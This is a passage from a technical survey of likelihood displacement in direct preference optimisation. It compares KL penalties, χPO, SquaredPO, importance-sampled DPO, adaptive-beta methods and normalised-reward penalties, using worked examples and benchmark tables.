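| 0 | 1.6% | 1.6% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.4 | 2.2% | 8.8% | 0.34 | 0.14 | 1.4 |
| 6 | 0.19% | 75% | 3.0 | 0.6 | 6 |
| 12 | 0.0006% | 98.5% | 4.1 | 1.2 | 12 |

The chosen sentence gains probability at first, then loses nearly all of it to "cat cat cat", which repeats the one word that distinguishes the chosen sentence from the rejected one. Fisch and colleagues prove that bag-of-words models shift probability towards this kind of repetition, and that the chosen response loses more probability when the two responses are similar. By the last row, KL is close to 4.16, the highest value possible here. A beta of 1 only slows this drift.

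Some of the original KL penalty does survive near the start of training. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, expand the loss around d = 0, which for DPO gives

L ≈ log 2 − βd/2 + β²d²/8

The squared term discourages large changes to the model. If the pairs were fresh samples from the current model, its gradient would be proportional to that of KL(π‖π_ref). But DPO uses a fixed dataset, and the match gets worse as the model moves away from the distribution that produced the dataset. In a small example with four possible answers, Nguyen and colleagues found that the two gradients nearly agreed at large betas but could point in opposing directions at small ones.

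They conclude that the brake pushes down the probability of both chosen and rejected responses, but their formula doesn't quite support this. For pairs sampled from the reference model, the brake pushes down responses with above-average log-ratios and pushes up those with below-average ones, with weights that sum to zero. Its real weakness is that it has no effect when all the dataset's responses lose probability together, because d does not change. The approximation also fails for large d, because it reaches its minimum at a reward difference of 2, whereas the true loss keeps falling.

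### Where the samples come from

An explicit KL penalty is an average, and what it protects depends on the responses it averages over.

| Source of samples | Quantity penalised | Extra cost | What it protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | Average of log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] | New responses throughout training | Keeps out answers the reference model would rarely write |
| Reference model | Average of log[π_ref(y)/π(y)] | Responses generated once, then an extra training pass on each | Answers the reference model often wrote |
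| Preference data | Average of log[π_ref(y)/π(y)] | Almost none | Likelihood of the chosen and rejected responses |

Suppose a trained model gives a certain kind of answer 10% of the time, and the reference model gave it once in a million. KL(π‖π_ref), which uses samples from the trained model, is then 1.06, while KL(π_ref‖π), which uses samples from the reference model, is only 0.11. If the trained model instead almost stops giving an answer that the reference model gave 10% of the time, the two values swap. Nguyen and colleagues think penalties based on samples from the model being trained are sensitive to their settings and take a lot of compute, because the sampling has to be repeated.

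A KL penalty on samples from the reference model amounts to supervised fine-tuning on the model's own earlier answers. Its average gradient is zero at the first step, because the reference model already predicts its own samples as well as any model can. The gradient grows as the trained model moves away from the reference model.

The preference-data version of the KL penalty needs only log-probabilities that DPO already computes. It matches the reference-sample version if the reference model generated the responses in the dataset. Otherwise, it preserves the likelihood of text written by people or other models. Unlike the NLL term, it also preserves the likelihood of the rejected responses.

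### Pessimistic DPO

Fisch and colleagues add the forward KL divergence to the loss:

L = DPO loss + γ · KL(π_ref‖π)

They reach this by much the same adversarial argument that Liu and colleagues used for the NLL term, but they use the reference model instead of the chosen responses as the baseline.

The penalty can be small and still matter. Increasing a pair's reward difference from 5 to infinity lowers its DPO loss by only 0.0067, so even a weak penalty can make the increase not worth its cost in KL. For a version that computes the penalty on the preference pair itself, Fisch and colleagues work out where the rejected response ends up if the chosen probability is fixed. In terms of the reward difference, the answer is

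m = log(β/γ − 1)

With beta at 0.1, a gamma of 0.01 gives a reward difference of 2.2, or a log-ratio gap of 22 nats. A gamma of 0.0001 gives 6.9, or 69 nats. The calculation assumes that the two probabilities can change independently, but in a language model they cannot.

IPO also has a finite target, but adding evidence for a preference can weaken that preference in the trained model. Suppose response c beats b and b beats a. IPO separates c from a by twice its target for a single pair. Adding a comparison in which c beats a should make the model more confident, but it shrinks the gap to 1.33 times the target, because IPO's loss pushes every compared pair to be exactly one target apart. In the same example, the extra comparison made no visible difference to pessimistic DPO.

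In their experiments, Fisch and colleagues used samples from the reference model, which had given slightly better results than the preference data in early trials. They fine-tuned PaLM-2-XS, a small Google model, on human-written summaries, then trained it for 10,000 steps on 30,000 pairs of summaries from TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts. Gamma rose from 0.0001 to 0.01 during this training.

The penalty slowed the growth of KL on reference samples, as intended. It also reduced the fall in likelihood of both the chosen and the rejected responses, even though it didn't use those responses. Fisch and colleagues show this only in plots and describe the effect on KL as the main one. A developer who wants to keep the chosen responses likely would probably do better with a term that acts on them directly.

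Pessimistic DPO reduced likelihood collapse, but its summaries were no better than those from distillation, which trains the implicit reward differences to match those of a separate reward model. Distillation gives each pair's log-ratio difference a finite target, the reward model's difference divided by beta, so beta again controls how far the pair moves. For example, a reward difference of 2 at a beta of 0.1 sets a target of 20 nats. The distilled models beat DPO and IPO when the longer summary won in at most half of the training pairs. These training sets were deliberately mismatched with the judge, which tended to favour longer summaries.

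The gain was small on Anthropic's helpfulness data, which had no such mismatch. A distilled model using several reward models won 65.8% of comparisons with the fine-tuned starting model, and DPO won 64.2%.

### Chi-squared plus KL

A developer can also keep the form of the DPO loss and change the divergence behind it. Let u be the probability ratio π(y)/π_ref(y). An f-divergence is the average of f(u) over samples from the reference model, for some function f with f(1) = 0. Putting it in place of KL in the RLHF objective gives the loss

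L = −log σ( β f′(u_w) − β f′(u_l) )

where f′ is the derivative of f. For KL, f(u) is u log u and f′(u) is log u + 1. The ones cancel, which leaves ordinary DPO.

Chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO), published at ICLR 2025, uses f(u) = ½(u − 1)² + u log u, so f′(u) = u + log u. The KL term, u log u, is necessary. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) shows that the derivation works only if f′(u) goes to minus infinity as u approaches zero (given that it has a limit there). With the chi-squared term alone, f′(u) falls only to −1, so the best model can give some responses zero probability, and their rewards cannot be recovered from it.

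The table shows the implicit reward of a response relative to one whose probability has not changed, with beta at 0.1. The last column is for SquaredPO, the method Pipano and colleagues propose.

| Change in probability | DPO | χPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times lower | −0.46 | −0.56 | −46 |
| 10 times lower | −0.23 | −0.32 | −2.3 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.7 times higher | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.037 |
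| 10 times higher | 0.23 | 1.13 | 0.023 |
| 100 times higher | 0.46 | 10.4 | 0.005 |

Under DPO's objective, a reward advantage of 0.46 is enough to make a response 100 times more probable. With the chi-squared term, the same increase requires an advantage of 10.4, because the penalty grows with the square of the probability ratio. A response whose probability rises from 0.1% to 10% adds about 0.46 to the KL term but 4.9 to the chi-squared term. The chi-squared term therefore discourages assigning high probability to answers that the reference model rarely gave.

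χPO penalises large decreases in likelihood almost the same as DPO does. If the chosen response has fallen by 20 nats and the rejected one by 70, as in the earlier worked example, both ratios are practically zero, so the χPO loss equals the DPO loss. χPO helps more when the decreases are smaller. Its gradient weights the rejected response by (1 + u_l)/(1 + u_w) relative to the chosen one. While the chosen response keeps its original likelihood, this factor drops towards a half as the rejected response falls, and the result is similar to DPO-Shift. Once the chosen response has lost a few nats, the factor returns to about 1.

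### Nonconvex divergences

Pipano and colleagues show that the loss does not require a convex function, although textbook f-divergences use one. They also show that every loss of this form follows from a weaker objective in which the penalty covers only the responses in the dataset, so minimising the loss gives no assurance about other responses.

Under that weaker objective, the best model gives every response in the dataset at most c times its reference probability, where u = c is the lowest point of f. This holds when c is at most 1 and some response outside the dataset has a reward at least as high as those inside it. For KL, c is 0.37, so chosen and rejected responses both lose at least 1 nat of log-probability. For χPO, c is 0.57.

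Pipano and colleagues therefore call a function displacement-resistant if its lowest point is at 1 or above. They prove that this condition is necessary, but not that it is sufficient. With c at exactly 1, the theorem no longer implies a fall, though the chosen response could still lose probability. A forced fall of 1 nat also explains little of the 20 to 60 nat falls seen in real runs.

SquaredPO uses f(u) = ½(log u)², which meets both conditions. Its derivative is (log u)/u, so the loss is the DPO loss with β replaced by β/u for each response. If a response's log-probability has fallen 5 nats below the reference, its beta is about 148 times β. Pipano and colleagues expect this to pull a chosen response's probability back towards its reference value when it falls.

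That account fits a pair the model ranks wrongly. If the model ranks the pair correctly, the large betas mainly stop training on it. With the paper's beta of 0.01, a chosen response down 3 nats and a rejected one down 5 give a DPO reward difference of 0.02, so the pair keeps 99% of its initial weight. The SquaredPO difference is 6.8, which leaves about 0.2%. SquaredPO also restrains increases. It gives a chosen response no further credit for rising by more than 1 nat, since (log u)/u, where u is the factor by which the response's probability has risen, peaks at u = 2.7.

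Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained on TL;DR for up to four epochs, with LoRA and the same settings for every loss. GPT-4 compared the trained models' summaries of 512 held-out posts with the starting model's.

| Training | Win rate, 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 4 epochs | AlpacaEval 2.0 after 1 epoch, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 51.8% | 45.0% | 34.7% | 29.6% |
| χPO | 51.2% | 48.9% | 48.3% | 29.3% |
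| SquaredPO | 50.8% | 50.6% | 51.0% | 29.2% |

DPO obviously overoptimises, while SquaredPO shows no sign of it. But SquaredPO never clearly beat the starting model, so much of its robustness may come from changing the model very little. The dataset could partly explain the lack of improvement, since its preferred summaries may be no better than what Llama already wrote. The experiments also used standard DPO settings, and SquaredPO might do better with settings chosen for it.

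The likelihood results track individual responses over training, which earlier studies rarely did. Of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first epoch of DPO, 99.6% kept losing it in each of the next three epochs, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. For Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, the figures were 35.6% under DPO and 1.6% under SquaredPO. Chosen responses still became less likely under SquaredPO, but by much less than under DPO.

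### Importance-sampled DPO

Nguyen and colleagues try to get the effect of sampling from the current model without generating anything. Importance sampling estimates an average over one distribution using samples from another, by weighting each sample by the ratio of its two probabilities. In their method, IS-DPO, each pair's DPO loss has the weight

w = min(u_w · u_l, ε)

The cap ε prevents a few pairs with very large ratios from dominating a batch. The paper describes an upper cap, but its formula has "max" where it should have "min". Its formula for estimating KL also inverts one ratio.

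The weighted loss is an unbiased estimate of the loss on fresh pairs from the current model if there is no cap and the pairs are sampled from the reference model. Neither condition holds for a dataset such as UltraFeedback, where other models wrote the answers. Even with the right samples, the estimate would be poor once the model mostly writes answers that the dataset does not contain.

The weights have a simpler effect, which Nguyen and colleagues compare to early stopping. If the chosen response is unchanged and the rejected one has fallen by 5 nats, the pair's weight is 0.0067. At a beta of 0.01, DPO would have kept training on that pair at nearly full strength. Displacement reduces the weight even sooner, because both ratios are then below 1. The weight can also fall to nearly zero for a pair that is training well, such as one in which the chosen response has gained 10 nats and the rejected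 one has lost 40.

The main test trained an already fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on TL;DR for two epochs at betas of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. A larger reward model served as the true preference, both supplying the preference labels and judging the results. Nguyen and colleagues compare the win rates that the methods reach at a given KL(π‖π_ref).

At a beta of 0.01, DPO, DPO with an NLL term and DPO with a length penalty all overoptimised. The baselines tended to perform best after 30% to 40% of the data, then got worse while KL kept rising. Only χPO and IS-DPO avoided this. IS-DPO levelled off at a square-root KL of about 5.5, or a KL of roughly 30 nats per summary. At a beta of 0.1, IS-DPO reached a higher KL than the other methods and won more often. IS-DPO's KL therefore depends less on beta, but it is not always low.

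Raising the cap let the model move further from the reference model, which increased KL. The win rate was highest, at about 92%, with log ε at 1 (a cap of 2.7), which also gave the highest KL of the settings tried. Raising the cap reduces bias but adds noise, because a very high cap can let a few pairs dominate the rest.

The dialogue models trained for one epoch at a beta of 0.05. The table shows win rates against the chosen responses in Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, averaged over three seeds. The last column is for models trained on UltraFeedback.

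| Training | Anthropic, reward model | Anthropic, GPT judge | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 81.8% | 71.1% | 5.8% |
| DPO with NLL term | 81.5% | 66.5% | 5.8% |
| DPO with length penalty | 83.9% | 58.0% | 3.7% |
| χPO | 81.3% | 67.2% | 6.9% |
| IS-DPO | 84.6% | 74.0% | 6.3% |

IS-DPO leads DPO by about 3 points with both judges, which makes the lead more believable. The GPT evaluation used only 256 prompts, so each win rate has a sampling error of nearly 3 points, although using the same prompts for every model should make the comparison somewhat more precise. On AlpacaEval, IS-DPO's gain over DPO amounts to about four of the 805 prompts. Nguyen and colleagues do not report the likelihood of the chosen responses, so the reduction in KL is the only direct evidence that the method preserves anything.

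### A different beta for each pair

Other methods keep the same loss but change beta during training. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) introduces ε-DPO, which chooses beta separately for every pair of responses by testing whether a slightly smaller or larger value would separate them better.

Training a model at each beta would be far too expensive, so Lee and colleagues estimate the neighbouring models from scores that DPO already computes. If f_θ and f_ref are the next-token scores of the trained and reference models, the estimates are

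smaller beta, β/(1 + ε): (1 + ε) · f_θ − ε · f_ref

larger beta, β/(1 − ε): (1 − ε) · f_θ + ε · f_ref

The first exaggerates the changes made by training, and the second partly undoes them. If the gap between the chosen and rejected log-probabilities grows steadily as beta gets smaller, the method uses the smaller beta for that pair. If the gap grows steadily as beta gets larger, it uses the larger one. Otherwise beta stays the same. The average beta over the batch becomes the starting beta for the next step.

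For small ε, this test reduces to a simple comparison. Let K be the KL divergence of the trained model's next-token predictions from the reference model's, summed over the positions in a response. The pair gets the smaller beta when

d > K_w − K_l

If the two responses have similar K, beta goes down for pairs the model ranks correctly and up for pairs it ranks wrongly. Consistent with this, Lee and colleagues found that in trained models, pairs that required a larger beta had smaller reward differences on average. An earlier method, β-DPO, does the opposite and raises beta when reward differences are large, on the theory that the model has little left to learn from such pairs.

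With ε at 0.01, one step changes beta by about 1%, but the changes accumulate. If 70% of pairs got the smaller beta and 30% the larger throughout 470 steps (about one epoch on UltraFeedback), beta would end at 16% of its initial value. In the experiments, larger values of ε made KL rise faster, along with the win rate. Because the method often loosens the penalty, it cannot be relied on to preserve likelihood.

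The benchmark models started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, with beta initially at 0.01. Each cell gives the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2.0 score, then the Arena-Hard win rate.

| Training | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0 / 22.3 | 17.1 / 12.6 |
| DPO | 40.3 / 32.6 | 26.8 / 16.3 |
| SimPO | 44.7 / 33.8 | 32.1 / 21.0 |
| ε-DPO | 46.4 / 36.7 | 35.6 / 17.2 |

Lee and colleagues took the DPO and SimPO scores from an earlier paper but tuned ε-DPO themselves over 12 settings, so small leads for ε-DPO are weak evidence that it is better. Its gains of 6 and 9 points over DPO on AlpacaEval are stronger evidence, though its gain on Arena-Hard with Mistral is under a point.

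A separate experiment measured KL divergence using Gemma-2-2B on Anthropic's dialogue data at four starting betas. ε-DPO reached a higher best win rate than DPO. It also reached a given win rate with less KL divergence than TR-DPO, which periodically moves the reference model towards the current one. TR-DPO had higher KL divergence because its penalty restrains the model less when the reference follows it.

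### A controller with a KL target

A controller can instead measure KL and adjust beta to keep it near a target. Chai (2026), in *Adaptive KL Control for Direct Preference Optimization in Instruction-Following LLMs*, published by AAAI, sets the target at 0.04 and updates beta after each step:

β ← β · exp( 0.01 · (KL − 0.04) / 0.04 )

Here KL is a running average. The controller ignores deviations of less than 10% and keeps the base beta between 0.05 and 2. A second, faster adjustment multiplies the base beta by 1 + 4H, where H measures the uncertainty of the model's predictions on the current batch. Chai does not say whether the target is per token or per response, which makes a large difference because a KL of 0.04 per token comes to 4 nats over a 100-token answer.

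The rule raises beta when KL is too high. This is right for RLHF, where beta directly multiplies the KL penalty, but in DPO the effect depends on the pair. The weight on a pair's gradient is β · σ(−βd), where d is the pair's log-ratio gap. This weight grows with beta until the reward difference, βd, reaches about 1.28, and then shrinks. At a beta of 0.1, raising beta therefore increases the weight on every pair with a gap below about 13 nats. Chai says that a high beta amplifies updates and causes drift, and by that reasoning the rule could make early drift worse. The optimiser and learning rate also affect the outcome.

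The test was very small. Chai trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 300 UltraFeedback pairs for 120 steps, with four pairs per step and one random seed. This gives the KL rule little time to change beta. If KL stayed at twice the target throughout, beta would rise by 1% per step and end at 3.3 times its initial value. An H of 0.5 triples beta at once, so this faster adjustment may have mattered more.

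GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged answers to 200 prompts. The model trained with the controller won 86% of comparisons with a model trained at a fixed beta. It won 91% of comparisons with ε-DPO according to GPT-4o-mini but 64% according to Gemini, so the size of the advantage depends heavily on the judge. On safety prompts from Anthropic's data, it won only 30.5% of comparisons with the untrained model, though it did better than the other DPO models.

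Chai reports no KL or likelihood measurements, so we cannot tell from the win rates whether the controller held KL near 0.04 or whether doing so contributed to the better answers.

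## Conserving probability within each pair: effects on general ability and perplexity

A KL penalty is meant to keep the whole model near its reference. An alternative that takes less compute is to penalise changes in the combined probability of the two responses in each pair, so that probability lost by the rejected response goes to the chosen one and not to responses outside the data. Im, Danieli and colleagues tested such a penalty on three models in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (ICML 2026). They also measured general knowledge and reasoning, so their results help show whether these abilities decline when likelihood falls on preference data.

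### One equation for two probabilities

Im and colleagues trace likelihood displacement to log Z, the constant that cancels out of the DPO loss. They argue that the implicit reward's constant should stay fixed during training because a language model's probabilities always sum to 1. DPO has no term that keeps it fixed, and two responses per prompt are far too few to estimate it.

In the paper's example, the reference model gives response A a likelihood of 0.4 and responses B and C 0.3 each, and B is preferred to A in the only comparison. Suppose DPO lowers A's unnormalised likelihood to 0.1 and B's to 0.2. The three likelihoods now sum to 0.6, so after normalisation C's probability rises from 30% to 50%, even though C was not in the comparison.

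Earlier papers made the same diagnosis. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call the problem likelihood underdetermination and attribute it to DPO oversimplifying a regulariser. Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C-3DPO*, explain that the loss supplies one equation for two unknown probabilities.

Asadi and colleagues add a second equation, which keeps either the sum of the two probabilities or the sum of their logarithms at its starting value. If a model satisfies both equations exactly, the chosen response must gain probability and the rejected one must lose it. In practice they use a penalty, which doesn't guarantee this. The logarithmic version did better in comparisons with DPO that were judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

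Conserving the plain sum of the two probabilities works badly for long responses. With log-probabilities of −100 and −110, the chosen response supplies 99.995% of the sum. Conserving the sum then keeps the chosen response's probability almost unchanged and puts no limit on how far the rejected response's probability falls.

### The penalty and what it conserves

Im and colleagues avoid this by using each response's typical token probability, p, which is the exponential of its average log-probability per token. Their penalty is

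λ · ( log[ (p_w + p_l) / (p_w,ref + p_l,ref) ] )²

where the subscript "ref" marks values under the reference model. N-DPO adds this penalty to a version of DPO that averages log-probabilities over tokens, and N-SimPO adds it to SimPO.

For one-token responses, p is an ordinary probability. In the earlier three-response example, a and b start with a total probability of 0.9. The bad DPO solution reduces that total to 0.5 and incurs a penalty of 0.35λ. Moving all of the 0.9 to a incurs no penalty, leaves the worst response at 0.1 and raises the average true reward from 0.675 to 0.9.

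The next table applies the penalty to the earlier pair of 100-token responses, whose two outcomes have the same DPO loss.

| | Start | Chosen falls | Chosen rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities, chosen and rejected | −100, −110 | −120, −180 | −90, −150 |
| Typical token probability, chosen | 0.368 | 0.301 | 0.407 |
| Typical token probability, rejected | 0.333 | 0.165 | 0.223 |
| Total | 0.701 | 0.466 | 0.630 |
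| Penalty with λ at 0.1 | 0 | 0.017 | 0.001 |

The penalty favours a rise in the chosen response, as intended, but it is better understood as a pull on typical token probabilities than as literal conservation of probability. If the rejected response's log-probability falls to −150, keeping the total at 0.701 requires the chosen response's to rise to about −74, which makes the chosen response roughly 200 billion times more probable than at the start. Unlike an NLL term, the penalty has no effect when the total is at its starting value, pushes probabilities down when the total is higher, and raises the rejected response as well as the chosen one when the total is lower.

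The penalty's push is also weak at the published settings. In the "Chosen falls" column, its upward push on the chosen response is about 2% of the push from the preference loss with the values for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (beta 3, λ 0.025), and about 14% with the values for Mistral (beta 1, λ 0.1).

### A few tokens carry most of the fall

Im and colleagues also examined which tokens lose probability. After DPO on Llama, most tokens' log-probabilities had changed by less than 2.5 nats in either direction, but the token that lost the most in a response had typically fallen by about 10 nats, making it about 22,000 times less likely.

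For the other two models, they published counts of outliers, which are tokens that fell by more than 2 nats or the lowest 5% of tokens, whichever cut-off is stricter. The last two rows below are derived from their averages.

| After DPO | Mistral-7B-Instruct | OLMo-7B-SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens that are outliers | 4.9% | 1.8% |
| Average change, outliers | −4.09 nats | −5.90 nats |
| Average change, all other tokens | −0.10 nats | −0.05 nats |
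| Outliers' share of the net fall | 68% | 68% |

Some concentration is inevitable because outliers are by definition the tokens that fell furthest. If the changes followed a bell curve with the same average and spread, the same fraction of tokens would account for about 41% of the fall in each model. The real distributions are somewhat more lopsided.

This pattern could explain how answers improve while recorded responses become less likely. If the log-probabilities of two tokens in a 100-token response fall by 10 nats each and the other 98 do not change, the response becomes 485 million times less probable, as in the earlier worked example. But a model writing its own answer can use other tokens at those points and remain as fluent as before.

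Whether the answer improves depends on what the model writes instead, which the outlier counts do not measure. They also omit the tokens' starting probabilities. A fall of 4 nats frees 49% of the next-token probability if the token started at 50%, but less than 0.1% if it started at 0.1%. In Mistral, just over half the outliers were word fragments, and the most frequent individual tokens included the full stop, the newline, "the" and the comma. In OLMo, a fifth of the outliers were whitespace, nearly all newlines. Changes in layout and sentence length may therefore matter as much as changes in content.

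Im and colleagues argue that improbable tokens dominate the gradient because its formula divides by the token's probability. This is the same mistake Cho and colleagues make about rejected responses, since the division cancels. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to its own score is 1 minus its probability, so a one-in-ten-million token gets about twice the gradient of a token at 50%, though near-certain tokens do get very little. *OptProver* (2026), which trains models to write formal proofs, addresses unlikely tokens more directly by giving them less weight in the preference loss.

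The penalty reduced the largest falls on Llama, but not consistently across models. On Mistral, the average outlier fell by 6.02 nats under N-DPO, compared with 4.09 under DPO. On OLMo, the average outlier fell less under N-DPO, but there were 2,764 outliers, compared with 1,016 under DPO. The N-DPO runs used learning rates about three times higher, which may be why their token probabilities changed more.

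### Results on chat and general benchmarks

All three models trained for one epoch on UltraFeedback. Im and colleagues chose the settings by AlpacaEval 1 scores. For N-DPO, λ was 0.1 on Mistral, 0.025 on Llama and 0.05 on OLMo, and beta was 1 on Mistral and 3 on Llama and OLMo. DPO, which sums log-probabilities, used a beta of 0.03 on Mistral and OLMo and 0.01 on Llama.

Each cell gives the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2.0 score, then the change in average accuracy on seven tests of knowledge and common sense: MMLU, two ARC sets, HellaSwag, PIQA, SciQ and WinoGrande. The first row gives the starting accuracy.

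| Training | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | OLMo-7B-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2 / 64.9 | 18.8 / 68.2 | 4.5 / 61.5 |
| DPO | 23.7 / −2.8 | 21.7 / −3.2 | 9.0 / −1.6 |
| N-DPO | 25.5 / −1.0 | 25.0 / +3.0 | 9.9 / +0.7 |
| SimPO | 26.3 / −3.3 | 26.7 / +1.1 | 5.2 / −0.7 |
| N-SimPO | 26.1 / −3.4 | 25.5 / +3.7 | 8.7 / −4.8 |
| DPO with NLL term | 20.1 / +3.9 | 4.1 / +0.5 | 2.7 / −4.9 |
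| DPOP | 18.2 / +0.8 | 15.9 / +1.4 | 4.4 / +1.3 |

N-DPO beat DPO on both measures for every model. The results for SimPO were mixed, since on OLMo the penalty raised the chat score but lowered general accuracy by four points. A 14-point drop on ARC-Easy accounted for nearly half of that decline.

The abstract reports relative gains for Llama of over 20% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and over 9% on the general benchmarks. The general-benchmark figure matches the table, where average accuracy is 64.95% after DPO and 71.24% after N-DPO, a relative gain of 9.7%. But the unrounded AlpacaEval scores are 21.72 and 24.97, a relative gain of 15%, which is below the reported 20%.

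Much of the improvement may come from averaging log-probabilities over tokens, which N-DPO also does, rather than from conserving probability. Im and colleagues tested this by running the averaged loss without the penalty. On Llama it scored 28.5 without the penalty and 29.4 with it, though these scores do not match those in the main table, and the paper does not explain why. The penalty added 1.9 points on Mistral and 0.7 on OLMo. They ran this comparison only on AlpacaEval, so the paper does not separate the penalty's effect on general accuracy from that of averaging.

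The comparison with the NLL term is unreliable too. The Llama run with this term scored 76.4 on AlpacaEval 1 in the main table but 93.5 in the appendix, and 93.5 would be the highest score of any method. The run also gave the chosen response the higher reward in only 38% of UltraFeedback test pairs, which is worse than guessing. The paper lists no coefficients for the NLL term or DPOP.

### Likelihood as a predictor of general ability

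If falling likelihood damaged general ability, the runs with the largest falls should have lost the most accuracy. The outlier analysis includes the average change in log-probability per token, which allows a rough test.

| Run | Average change per token, nats | Change in general accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, DPO | −0.30 | −2.8 |
| Mistral, N-DPO | −0.48 | −1.0 |
| Mistral, SimPO | −0.93 | −3.3 |
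| Mistral, N-SimPO | −0.81 | −3.4 |
| OLMo, DPO | −0.16 | −1.6 |
| OLMo, N-DPO | −0.38 | +0.7 |
| OLMo, SimPO | −0.06 | −0.7 |
| OLMo, N-SimPO | −0.06 | −4.8 |

In these eight runs, the average fall in likelihood was a poor guide to general accuracy. On OLMo, the run with the largest fall was the only one to gain accuracy, and the run with the smallest fall lost the most. On Mistral, N-DPO lowered likelihood more than DPO did but lost less accuracy. Eight runs are too few to be conclusive, and the paper does not specify whether the tokens come only from chosen responses.

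Supervised fine-tuning is another test, because it is designed to raise the likelihood of its target responses. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) trained seven instruction-tuned models of 4 to 80 billion parameters on legal and medical data, then compared them with the originals on 28 benchmarks. Scores fell by an average of 12.7% after supervised fine-tuning and 2.4% after DPO, or 2.7% when DPO ran under matched training conditions. *Surgical Post-Training* reports the same contrast in mathematics training. Fine-tuning on correct answers steadily lowered IFEval scores, while DPO left them stable or slightly higher. A variant that used only correct answers but scored them relative to the reference model was as stable as DPO, so the stability apparently came from scoring against the reference model and did not require rejected answers.

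Najafi and Fyshe (2025), in *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*, reach the opposite result, though they do not present it as one about fine-tuning. Their method, MMPO, preserved average accuracy on ten general tasks better than DPO and SimPO did, in models from 135 million to 8 billion parameters. The loss in their published code is

−log(e^(s_w) + e^(s_l)) − log σ(s_w − s_l)

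where each s is a response's log-probability plus a constant. The two parts add up to exactly −s_w. The code therefore performs supervised fine-tuning on the chosen response, and neither the rejected response nor beta has any effect on the gradient. This would also explain why Najafi and Fyshe found the method so stable across values of beta.

Imitation thus did more harm than DPO in two studies and less in the third. The data may explain the difference, since Najafi and Fyshe started from models already fine-tuned on general chat and continued with similar material, whereas Thede and colleagues moved finished models into specialist fields. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, show that the choice of data also matters within DPO. They grouped preference pairs by the gap between the reference model's average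 per-token log-probabilities for the two responses. Training on the group with the smallest gaps reduced general ability by 0.08 points, and the loss rose to 0.84 points by the fourth group. Preference accuracy improved by 3.33 points in both groups.

DPO's effect on general ability also depends on beta. *GAW-PO* (2026) reports that average benchmark performance under DPO peaked at a beta of about 0.02 and fell sharply at lower values, while a version that reweights individual tokens kept improving as beta fell. Im and colleagues used a beta of 0.01 for their Llama baseline, so some of DPO's decline there may be due to the low beta.

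At ordinary settings, DPO often does little damage to general ability. *LSC-DPO* (2026) compares DPO with four variants on six general measures. On Qwen3-8B, all five averages were within one point of each other. On Llama3-8B, four were within 0.7 points, but R-DPO, which penalises length, was about five points below DPO. In *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), which teaches models new facts, the preference stage raised the average on six benchmarks by 0.2 points for Qwen3 and lowered it by 2.1 points for Gemma4.

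Such averages can hide losses in particular abilities. Thede and colleagues found that DPO largely preserved factual knowledge but lowered multilingual scores by about 9%. It also weakened refusals of unsafe requests by 7.1% in Llama models and 1.1% in Qwen models.

Gains in benchmark scores can also be misleading. When *Style-Debiased DPO* tested an instruction-tuned Gemma4 model without its usual chat format, the model scored 29% on MMLU, close to chance. Further training on plain text raised this to 53%, mainly by restoring the model's ability to handle the test format. Llama's MMLU score rose by 4 to 8 points under most of the losses that Im and colleagues tried, and this is more likely to reflect a change in how the model handles the format than new knowledge from UltraFeedback.

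### Perplexity on other text

Perplexity on ordinary text would be a more direct check, because it needs no answer format. Measurements are scarce, and the clearest are from 2024. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that DPO on pairs of toxic and non-toxic text raised GPT-2's perplexity on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, from 21.7 to 23.3, an increase of 0.07 nats per token. *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO* (2024) used only 2,000 pairs of the same kind, and GPT-2 medium's perplexity rose from 29.70 to 29.86, less than the variation between runs. Average accuracy on seven general tasks rose by 1.1 points for Mistral-7B and changed by about half a point or less for three other models.

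These results are weaker evidence than they appear, because the training pairs were built from WikiText-2 and the test text was therefore related to the training data. Perplexity on other kinds of text could have risen more.

*BehaviorBox* (2025) found a larger change in a general-purpose model. The DPO version of OLMo-7B had a perplexity nearly 3 points higher than the pretrained version, but that gap includes the effect of the supervised fine-tuning that came before DPO. The DPO version was still better at predicting words in set phrases such as "have a word with".

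None of these studies compares perplexity on unrelated text after DPO with and without a likelihood regulariser. The comparison would take little compute, since it needs only one pass of each finished model over text that neither training stage used.

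## Choosing coefficients across methods and base models

Every remedy for likelihood displacement has at least one coefficient to set. Published values for the NLL term alone range from 0.00005 to 1. Much of that range is explained by differences in beta and in whether the code sums or averages over tokens.

### A 2026 sweep of the NLL coefficient

Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, tried NLL coefficients of 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. They fine-tuned the pretrained Llama-3-8B on 200,000 UltraChat dialogues, then trained it for one epoch on UltraFeedback. A coefficient of 0.03 gave the best AlpacaEval 2.0 result. The last column below shows the share of held-out pairs in which the trained model assigns a higher probability to the chosen response than to the rejected one, without comparison to any other model.

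| Training | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2.0, raw | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 24.3% | 21.9% | 55.9% |
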